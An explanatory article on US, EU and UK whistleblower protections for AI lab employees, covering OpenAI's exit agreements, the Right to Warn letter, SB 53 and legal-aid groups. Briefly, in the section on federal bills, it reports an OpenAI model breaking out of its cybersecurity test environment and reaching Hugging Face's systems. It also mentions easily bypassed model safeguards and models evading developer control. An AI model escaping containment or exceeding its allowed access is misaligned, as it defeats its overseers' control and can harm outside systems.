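# Consulting a whistleblower lawyer before raising concerns at an AI lab

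## What the advice says and how it reached AI labs

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone who can act on it. Lawyers and support groups who work with whistleblowers at AI companies advise workers to speak to a lawyer who represents them, not the company, before they report a concern, copy a document or sign anything. The advice is much older than the AI industry, but it gained attention there in 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned.

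Organizations that give this advice to AI workers differ in how strongly they word it. The narrowest version comes from Encode, an AI policy advocacy group. Its guide *Whistleblower Protections*, which experts in whistleblower law vetted in July 2025, says employees should see an attorney "before making any disclosures that might conflict with a signed agreement". The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at the leading AI companies, wants them to get legal guidance early, "even before raising anything internally and before any external contact". The bluntest wording is in The Signals Network's *The Tech Worker Handbook*, which Ifeoma Ozoma created after speaking out about discrimination at Pinterest. She tells tech workers: "Talk to a lawyer ASAP. Your lawyer works for you."

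For example, an engineer who wants to tell her manager that the team skipped a safety test would need a lawyer under AIWI's wording but probably not under Encode's, since an ordinary confidentiality agreement does not stop her from talking to her own manager. AIWI's reason is that early guidance "determines what protections are available". That is overstated, because statutes determine what protections exist, but a worker's first report can determine whether they cover her. AIWI also says that most insiders seek support "(far) too late", but it gives no figures, and it runs a service that refers insiders to lawyers.

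### Why the order matters

In most of the United States, employment is at-will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, threats or other punishment for making a report, but only if the report is a protected disclosure. The report's content, recipient and manner must all meet the conditions of a particular law. A worker who would be protected if she reported something to a regulator may not be protected if she gives the same facts to a reporter, and she cannot withdraw a disclosure once she has made it.

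Contracts also limit what workers can say. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing an employer's confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even using public facts. In 2021 the journalist Matt Drange reviewed 36 such agreements from tech workers for Insider, and The Signals Network reprints his findings. Every separation agreement in the set contained a non-disparagement clause, and more than two-thirds of the workers were unsure what their agreements stopped them from saying. The workers had chosen to share their contracts with a reporter, so that figure may not hold for tech workers in general. Jodi Short, a law professor who has studied NDAs, told Drange that many of the agreements are unenforceable but never reach a court, because the threat of a lawsuit is enough to silence most people.

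Mary Inman, a whistleblower lawyer at the firm Constantine Cannon, says that talking to a lawyer never breaks an NDA. She bases this on attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, made to obtain legal advice, from being disclosed against the client's will. The Signals Network's *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials Whistleblowers Glossary* (2021) adds that the client must have a reasonable expectation of privacy, which is a good reason to keep such messages off a work laptop. Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project, makes an exception for classified information, which is risky to pass to a lawyer who lacks the right clearance. AI staff on classified government contracts would have to take that risk seriously.

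Inman and Devine developed their views outside AI companies. Inman works on tips to financial regulators, and Devine's organisation has represented more than 8,000 whistleblowers, many of them from government. Early legal advice is routine in both fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor-protection law and pays awards for some tips, lets people submit tips anonymously through an attorney. In *The Corporate Whistleblower's Survival Guide* (2011), Devine and Tarek Maassarani wrote that a good attorney helps at every step, partly by steering a disclosure through the safest channels before any reprisal happens. But they also wrote that one aggressive phone call from the television programme *60 Minutes* can do more to stop retaliation than 100 hours of a top lawyer's time.

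### Whom the company's lawyers represent

Under US professional rules, a lawyer in a company's legal department represents the company, not the employee who asks a question. Even a kind and honest company lawyer is not allowed to advise an employee against the company's interest. If privilege covers a conversation between them, it belongs to the company, which can waive it and use what the employee said. Human resources staff also work for the employer. Part of their job is to limit its exposure to legal claims, and they owe the employee none of the confidentiality that her own lawyer would.

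OpenAI is the best-documented example among AI labs, largely because it published its policy before its rivals did. Its internal channels for concerns run through its legal team, which would also represent the company in a dispute. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* calls this a major conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directs questions about the policy to the same team and asks staff not to conduct their own investigations. That request is sensible from the company's side, but for the employee it means that the company assembles most of the record.

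OpenAI's revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises protection from retaliation, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone. But under the policy, retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management". A dismissed whistleblower and her employer are likely to disagree about whether the dismissal was retaliation or performance management, and the company will have its lawyers' view from the first day.

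### OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years and announced his resignation in April 2024 on the web forum LessWrong. In a comment on 11 May, he added that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. By refusing, he risked losing equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Gantt, writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor, values the equity at about $1.7 million; other estimates run to $2 million. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he explained that he wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". The confidentiality terms he had signed on joining still limited what he could say.

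Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms. Departing employees who signed promised never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested (already earned) equity. Piper reported that paperwork from the start of the job made keeping vested units conditional on signing a "general release" at departure. Most lawyers understand a general release as a waiver of legal claims, but the one OpenAI sent also contained the non-disparagement clause. A lawyer consulted in an employee's last week could explain the problem but could not undo the earlier signature, which is a fair argument for taking "before you sign anything" to include the offer letter.

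In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees also had only seven days to sign their termination documents. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The practice seems to have gone back to 2017, and it lasted partly because everyone who signed also promised not to warn employees who left later.

OpenAI retreated quickly, contacting Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". In the same post, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, he said the company had never clawed back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents signed by Altman and other senior executives, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI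 Used Equity to Silence Dissent* recounts. The signatures make his denial harder to accept, though they don't prove that he read every clause. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard papers and to release people from existing clauses, except where the obligation was mutual.

It is uncertain how many people it released. AIWI counts five who have said publicly that they were released, while one estimate is that more than 500 may have signed. The retreat was a company's promise, made under pressure from bad press. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that it did not change the law, so any other AI company could still offer its staff similar terms. Anthropic, a rival lab, had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements until it began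 removing them in June 2024. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, scored companies on whether they had said clearly that such agreements do not restrict safety-related whistleblowing. It gave Anthropic ten points out of ten, OpenAI and Google seven, and Meta and xAI zero.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). Seven signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked at DeepMind. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart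 Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
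3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

The last request is the most radical, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should raise concerns first through an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they wrote, employees should keep the freedom to take concerns to the public. The signatories addressed all four requests to companies, but in September Saunders (2024) asked a Senate committee for a clear point of contact and legal protections for whistleblowers.

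The signatories justified their requests by arguing that AI companies hold a great deal of information about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it, so insiders are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But ordinary whistleblower protections, they wrote, "focus on illegal activity", and no regulation yet covered many of the dangers that worried them.

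Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with an invented case. A company's own tests show that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, releases the model anyway and misdescribes the test results in public. It is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. When Bullock and Arnold wrote, it was also doubtful that an employee could do anything if she was fired for confidentially reporting the results to a government agency.

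The signatories' claim was a little too broad, since some states, including New York, also protect reports of serious dangers to public health or safety. But it was accurate for California's general whistleblower statute, which covers only violations of law. Bullock and Arnold call that statute the most important existing protection for staff at the leading labs. An employee in 2024 would have had to ask a lawyer whether a danger could also count as a violation, and the answer might well have been no. California's SB 53 of 2025 has since narrowed this gap in protection, and a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would narrow it further.

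The group's lawyer was Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School. AIWI reports that he worked without charge and that he approached Kokotajlo after reading the Vox story. Lessig therefore became involved after the refusal that put the equity at risk, so the best-known case in the field is not an example of consulting a lawyer before acting. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 he asked a federal court to hear twelve former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

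OpenAI responded to the letter by agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial and pointing to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. Google did not respond to the press. Signing does not appear to have hurt the named signatories' careers. Nanda leads a research team at DeepMind, Saunders and Ziegler work at Anthropic, and Kokotajlo runs his own research group. But these researchers have scarce skills, and all except Nanda had already left the company they were criticising, so their experience is weak evidence about what would happen to a less sought-after employee who spoke up from inside.

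### What lab employees know about their protections

There is little evidence on what lab staff in general understand about raising concerns. The main source is an anonymous survey by AIWI, then called OAISIS. According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), the survey found that employees either did not know of channels for raising concerns or feared retaliation if they used them. One respondent had "no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms" in government and believed that using them would have breached a confidentiality agreement. That belief was at least partly wrong, because an NDA cannot stop a worker from reporting unlawful activity to the government. A short conversation with a lawyer would have corrected it. Another respondent thought that an anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective way to raise an urgent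 and serious concern, but disclosures to journalists are the least likely to be covered by whistleblower laws.

These remarks are telling, but they cannot support an estimate. Wilson and colleagues don't give the survey's date, the number of respondents or any percentages, and they say the full results are still to come. They were also arguing for the federal bill, and one of them, Karl Koch, founded the organisation that ran the survey. Gantt mentions an anonymous survey from 2024 that may be the same one, but he cites a finding on a different subject, that many employees at DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic worried about how their employers were developing AI.

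AIWI has since opened a new survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The survey covers barriers to speaking up and the channels people use, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works, so even a large response may not show how well staff at any single lab understand their position.

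## Which reports the law protects

No single US statute protects every private-sector worker who reports wrongdoing or danger. Congress has passed many narrow laws covering subjects such as meat safety, tax evasion and airline safety. Stephen Kohn, a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers, put the number at about 60 in TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*. The states have added their own. Each law specifies which subjects a report can cover and who can receive it.

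### Fraud against investors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron. Its whistleblower section, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1514A* (GovInfo, 2022), forbids public companies to punish an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or another fraud on shareholders. She can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The section also covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent company's consolidated accounts. She cannot sign these rights away, and an agreement to take future disputes to private arbitration does not bind her for these claims. She must file a complaint with the Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation, or of learning about it, so she can lose the claim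 if she waits for an internal investigation to finish.

Until recently the Act was of little use at several leading labs because they were private. Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project told TechTarget in 2024 that tech workers at private companies like OpenAI were "very vulnerable legally". Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams already belonged to public companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (Associated Press, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is still private. In June it had taken the first step towards a listing by filing confidentially with the SEC, but it had not decided on timing (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). A confidential filing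 alone does not bring a company under Sarbanes-Oxley.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also protects people who report securities violations, and it applies to private employers too. A worker who wins under it receives double back pay, a remedy that Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, would like to see in AI statutes. But the Act protects only those who report to the SEC. Digital Realty, a property company, fired Paul Somers after he reported possible securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection "does not extend to an individual, like Somers" (quoted in Fox Rothschild, *Justices Say Dodd-Frank's Whistleblower Protections Cover Only Those Who Report to SEC*). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018)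 explains that the Court rejected a broader reading that would have protected purely internal reports.

If an Anthropic engineer tells only her manager that the company has misled investors, and the company fires her for it, she has a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley but not under Dodd-Frank. An OpenAI engineer who does the same has no claim under either law while her employer remains private, and would have to rely on state law. Either engineer would gain Dodd-Frank's protection by reporting to the SEC before the company acts against her. A lawyer could explain this in ten minutes, and the advice is much more useful before a dismissal than after it.

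SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The largest penalty reported in National Law Review's *SEC Enforcement Director Highlights Increased Penalties for Violations of Whistleblower Rule* is the $18 million that J.P. Morgan paid in January 2024. The bank had regularly asked retail clients to sign releases that barred them from contacting the SEC voluntarily. The SEC has also found unlawful wording in severance agreements and employment contracts. *Foot Locker Fine Illustrates SEC's Whistleblower Priorities* (Richman, 2026) reports a much smaller penalty of $148,000 against Foot Locker. These penalties do not compensate the worker, so the rule is more useful for resisting a threatening NDA than for recovering lost pay.

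### Trade secrets

The evidence for a concern at an AI lab is often a trade secret as well, such as an unpublished test result. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. They must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", in the passage that LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* quotes. (LawAI is a legal research group, and Bullock and Arnold published their article on its site.)

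The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, or disclosures about dangers that break no law. It also does not stop an employer from firing the worker. Mary Inman's assurance that talking to a lawyer never breaks an NDA is therefore most reliable when the worker suspects a violation of the law. A worker who thinks a planned release is dangerous but lawful would do better to describe the problem to her lawyer in general terms first, and let the lawyer judge whether it might involve a violation before she shares technical detail.

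### California's two statutes

Most people who build frontier models in the United States work in California, where the main protection is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (Justia, 2024) protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is disclosing a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She may report to any government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section applies even when reporting problems is part of her job. This matters to safety researchers and red-teamers, who attack models to find flaws, because employers in some other states can argue that reports made as part of the job aren't protected.

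Section 1102.5 has two weaknesses for AI staff. It does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, which gives a lab an obvious defence. The civil penalty is also limited to $10,000 per employee for each violation, although a worker who sues successfully can recover damages and may recover her lawyer's fees.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). For most employees, its main effect is to turn several safety promises into legal duties. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must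 publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a lab that fails in any of these duties now breaks state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the failure, whatever her role. But it is not always public which companies have crossed the computing threshold. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI, though the list is probably longer by now.

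SB 53 also protects some reports of danger where nobody has broken the law. This part is much narrower. It applies only to a "covered employee", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

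- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Bullock and Arnold imagine a case in which a human directs cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below SB 53's threshold. SB 53 would probably not protect an engineer who reported the danger. But if investors relied on the company's false account of its test results, a lawyer might find her protection under securities law.

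The definition of a covered employee is also unclear. LawAI thinks it could include everyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can be a critical safety incident. It could also include only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. The courts may have to decide. Neither reading covers contractors, unless they persuade a court that they are really employees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that such qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive.

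Section 1107.1 also limits who can receive a protected report. According to its text on FindLaw, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, even though companies send their own incident reports there. The section therefore wouldn't protect an employee who wrote to that office about a danger that broke no law. If she were reporting a violation, section 1102.5 would protect her, since it covers reports to any government agency.

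Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. A covered employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but protection from retaliation requires meeting the stricter test of reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no retaliation claim. If she does meet the stricter test and shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

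### Dangers that no statute covers

In June 2024, before SB 53, Kohn and Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, gave TechTarget different accounts of what protects a worker whose concern fits none of these laws. Kohn relied on the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. About 45 states, including California, recognise a public policy exception to at-will employment, which bars employers from firing someone for a reason that conflicts with a clearly established public policy. Kohn said that a whistleblower need not prove an actual violation, and that the exception should protect an AI developer with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact". Rapp said that at the federal level such a person "would have little protection" unless the concern fit a statute. He gave the example of a company lying to its investors about the risks of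 its AI as a concern that could fit one.

Both could be right, since Kohn was describing state law and Rapp federal law. It is harder to say how far the state exception reaches. California's Supreme Court requires the policy to have a basis in a constitution, statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), it allowed an inspector to sue over his dismissal after he objected to shipments of defective aircraft parts, because federal safety regulations expressed the policy he was defending. In 2024 an AI engineer would have struggled to name a comparable rule. She could now cite SB 53, although the company would reply that the legislature deliberately set the law's threshold high. LawAI says that even with a lawyer it is often difficult to predict whether common-law protection will apply. Kohn's argument could help an employee who has already been dismissed, but it would be unwise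 to rely on it when planning a disclosure.

The table applies these rules to an engineer who works in California for a large, publicly traded frontier developer. It assumes she has reasonable grounds for her concern.

| Her concern | Report to her manager | Report to a regulator | Report to an outside evaluator | Report to a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawful but dangerous release | SB 53, if she is a covered employee and the danger meets the catastrophic-risk definition; otherwise perhaps the public policy exception | The same, but SB 53 applies only if she goes to the attorney general or a federal authority | No clear protection | No clear protection |
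| A false statement to investors | Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5 | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1102.5 and Dodd-Frank, if she goes to the SEC | No clear protection | No clear protection |
| A breach of the published safety framework | Section 1102.5, and SB 53 if she is a covered employee | Section 1102.5; also SB 53, if she is a covered employee and goes to the attorney general or a federal authority | No clear protection | No clear protection |

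If her employer were private, she would lose Sarbanes-Oxley from the middle row but keep the rest. She is most likely to wrongly assume a report is protected when she makes it to an outside evaluator, because labs often hire evaluators to test models and staff may talk to them every week. The lab's permission to share results is contractual and does not make the evaluator a recipient under any of these statutes. SB 53 also does not protect evaluators if a lab drops them for reporting what they found.

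### Bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover much of the first row. It would protect reports that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it would set no minimum number of deaths. It would also protect reports of violations of law and of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model's weights. Bullock and Arnold explain that workers could report to appropriate government officials or inside the company, and that no contract could waive their rights. Reports to the media or watchdog groups would remain unprotected, and reports of highly speculative harms probably would too.

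An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body could not have been sure of protection. SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks, but she would have needed reason to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the AWPA, she would only have had to show that she reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger, a standard that federal employees have used for decades.

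The bill was still pending on 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues published their article. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave these protections their best chance of a vote, and they preferred it to the bill in one respect, because it also covers contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections, but they considered Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals. Employees cannot rely on any of these proposals until Congress enacts it.

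### New York, the EU and the UK

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects private-sector workers, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state that goes beyond violations of law, but Illinois has a similar standard, which LawAI quotes. To be protected in New York when she goes to a public body, a worker must first make a good-faith effort to notify her employer, unless an exception applies, such as an imminent and serious danger. Dodd-Frank, by contrast, protects her only once she has gone to the SEC, so a New York employee with a concern about both safety and investors would need advice on how to satisfy both laws.

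The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in the fields it lists. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of that Act, from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The directive also protects some workers who go public, for example when an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time or when there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Ganz and Koch call such protection "unprecedented in the US" and advise American lawmakers against attempting it. Their description is fair for the statutes available to staff at private AI labs, but too strong for federal employees, whose own statute can protect disclosures to the press.

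UK law matters most to staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which amended the Employment Rights Act 1996, protects workers who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law and only one person is at risk. The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Workers can report to their employer or to a regulator on an official list, and under much stricter conditions to a journalist. Telling a legal adviser about such a concern to get advice is also a protected disclosure.

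## Finding, questioning and paying a lawyer

An employee of an AI lab gets the most from a lawyer if she calls before she copies documents, talks to outsiders, signs exit papers or makes an internal report that her managers may contest. The internal report is the easiest to overlook because it feels like ordinary work. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, described what usually happens in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. An employee raises a concern, her manager disagrees, and she takes it one level up. She doesn't think of herself as a whistleblower, but her manager may already be annoyed enough to mark her down at the next performance review.

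Koch also reported that in AIWI's survey of lab insiders, more than 90% could not name a single organisation that supports whistleblowers, and about half had little confidence in their ability to judge how serious a risk was. AIWI spread the survey partly through its own network, and people in that network probably know more than their colleagues about where to find help. The figures fit AIWI's view that most insiders seek support too late, though they don't measure when anyone sought it. It is also hard to show from known cases that early advice changes the outcome, because for three of the six named whistleblowers AIWI has studied (Timnit Gebru, Shane Jones and Jack Poulson), it is not public whether they had formal legal backing.

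OpenAI removed the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, from its GPT-4 red team for talking to people outside the company. In late 2022, he tested the model before its release as an outside member of the team and found the safety measures trivially easy to break. When OpenAI's staff would not answer his questions, he asked friends in AI safety whether he was right to worry, and then spoke to a member of the board. OpenAI had not asked him to sign an NDA when he joined, and he was unsure whether one bound him. A lawyer could have advised him on that in confidence, but probably could not have kept him on the red team, and Labenz accepts that OpenAI might have dropped him anyway for bypassing its staff.

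A worker who copies documents too early can lose financial help as well as her job. The defence funds listed in AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* will not support the disclosure of illegally obtained information. It is often unclear whether a particular file would count as illegally obtained, so she should ask a lawyer before downloading it.

### Where to look

Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project says there is "no easy roster of lawyers for tech whistleblowers", because each person needs something different. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with Lawyers*, which quotes him, sorts lawyers by the problem they solve. An employment lawyer handles retaliation, NDAs and severance terms, while a reward lawyer files tips with regulators that pay for them. Someone who has already copied files may need an intellectual property lawyer or a criminal defence lawyer. A whistleblower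 who needs an employment lawyer should look for one who represents employees, not employers.

The table compares some of the main options. The nonprofits' details come largely from AIWI's *Contact Hub* and legal fees page, and a worker should confirm the terms before relying on them.

| Organisation | What it does | Are conversations privileged? | Cost to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto | Private law firm that files tips for awards and brings retaliation claims | Yes | Usually a share of any award |
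| Whistleblower Aid | Nonprofit law group that represents clients and prepares them for Congress and the media | Yes | Free, apart from a small share of any SEC award |
| Psst | Nonprofit with its own lawyers and an encrypted store for information | Yes, with its lawyers | Free |
| The Signals Network | Nonprofit that offers legal, media, housing and psychological support | Yes, according to AIWI | Free |
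| LASST | Nonprofit that gives legal advice and grants to pay outside lawyers | Yes | Free |
| Government Accountability Project | Nonprofit that represents corporate and government whistleblowers | Yes | Reduced rates, or free for some clients |
| AIWI | Nonprofit that runs Third Opinion and refers insiders to lawyers | No | Free |

Stephen Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, brought the SEC complaint over OpenAI's employment agreements. Its best-known client is Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who exposed how the Swiss bank helped Americans evade tax. The US tax authority awarded him $104 million in 2012, but he was still prosecuted for his own part in the scheme and had finished his prison sentence shortly before the award.

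John Tye founded Whistleblower Aid after making disclosures about US government surveillance in 2014. Its most famous client is Frances Haugen, who took tens of thousands of internal documents from Facebook and was one of the first corporate whistleblowers the group represented. Tye told Julia Angwin of The Markup that a mutual colleague had suggested Haugen get in touch, and that their first call, over the encrypted app Signal, lasted about 20 minutes. Her lead counsel, Andrew Bakaj, accompanied her when she testified to Congress and to the British, French and European parliaments, according to Compass Rose Legal Group's *Andrew P. Bakaj Serves as Lead Counsel to Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2022). Tye told Gizmodo that the group had also helped her prepare to testify. While she was still anonymous, the group raised money for her legal and strategic support through a public appeal,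 Whistleblower Aid's *Support Frances Haugen, Facebook's Whistleblower*.

Whistleblower Aid has no publicly known clients from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. About half of its cases are in tech, according to AIWI, and it may have anonymous AI clients. The nearest public case is at Meta. A letter to two senators, *Meta’s Retaliatory Termination of Two Anonymous Whistleblowers Cooperating with Senator Grassley*, names Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge as Whistleblower Aid clients whom Meta dismissed after they cooperated with a Senate committee. Meta develops AI models, but that alone does not make the two men AI-lab whistleblowers.

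Psst is designed for people who have seen only part of a problem. An insider can speak to one of its lawyers at once, or deposit information in its encrypted "Safe" and wait. AIWI's *Psst* explains that the legal team contacts a depositor only when another person's deposit matches, and then asks whether the depositor would like advice on coming forward together. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, sees this as an answer to a common cause of delay, which is waiting for others to come forward first. Mark MacGann, who exposed Uber's lobbying, waited many months for worried colleagues to do so. However, a match may never come. An employee who has already suffered retaliation should speak to a lawyer immediately because of the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline. Psst's lawyers are licensed to practise in California, New York and Washington.

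LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) runs the only one of these funds specifically for AI safety. It can pay for outside lawyers and court costs in US matters, but not for therapy, security or living expenses. Psst and The Signals Network can help with all three. AIWI recommends approaching one organisation first, so fewer people know about the case, and contacting several at once only when time is short. Staff at Google DeepMind in London can start with Protect, a British charity that gives free advice in about 3,000 cases a year.

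### Third Opinion

AIWI is not a law firm, and it warns people not to send it details of their concern because a court could later order those details to be disclosed. Its Third Opinion service, launched in late 2024, is for insiders who are not sure they have anything to report. The insider sends a question through an anonymous tool that runs on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. She leaves out her identity, her employer and any confidential information. AIWI helps her sharpen the question, agrees with her on which independent experts to ask, and passes on their answers. If she is still worried, AIWI introduces her to a lawyer free of charge. The lawyer can then consult the same experts under privilege.

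For example, an engineer could ask whether a certain kind of evaluation normally includes a certain check, but she could not safely ask about her own lab's unreleased results. Because frontier AI is a small field, an expert might also guess her employer from a very specific question. Third Opinion is therefore best for technical doubts that she can put in general terms. If she already knows what she saw and wants to know her rights, she should go straight to a lawyer.

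### The first conversation

The worker should use her own phone or computer and a private account. Whistleblower Aid suggests installing the Tor browser on a personal machine before visiting its website. She should not attach evidence to her first message. The Government Accountability Project does not accept documents with an application for help, and asks for them later if it needs them.

An employee should ask the firm to check for conflicts of interest before she describes the problem. The firm will need the names of her employer and anyone else likely to be on the other side, and usually her own name. The big labs use many large law firms, so a firm may well have to turn her down.

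*How to Stay Healthy and Well When an AI Frontier Lab Doesn't Like You*, an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that several large firms refused its author's case because a senior executive of the lab had apparently called each of them for a consultation and deliberately shared just enough confidential information to create a conflict. One firm found the problem only after completing its intake process. The post calls this a common tactic, but it names neither the lab nor the firms, and nobody has corroborated the account. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, someone who contacts a lawyer in order to disqualify that lawyer does not gain the protection of a prospective client, though a cautious firm might still decline the case. Whether or not the story is true, the post's advice to get written confirmation that there is no conflict before sharing any details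 is sound.

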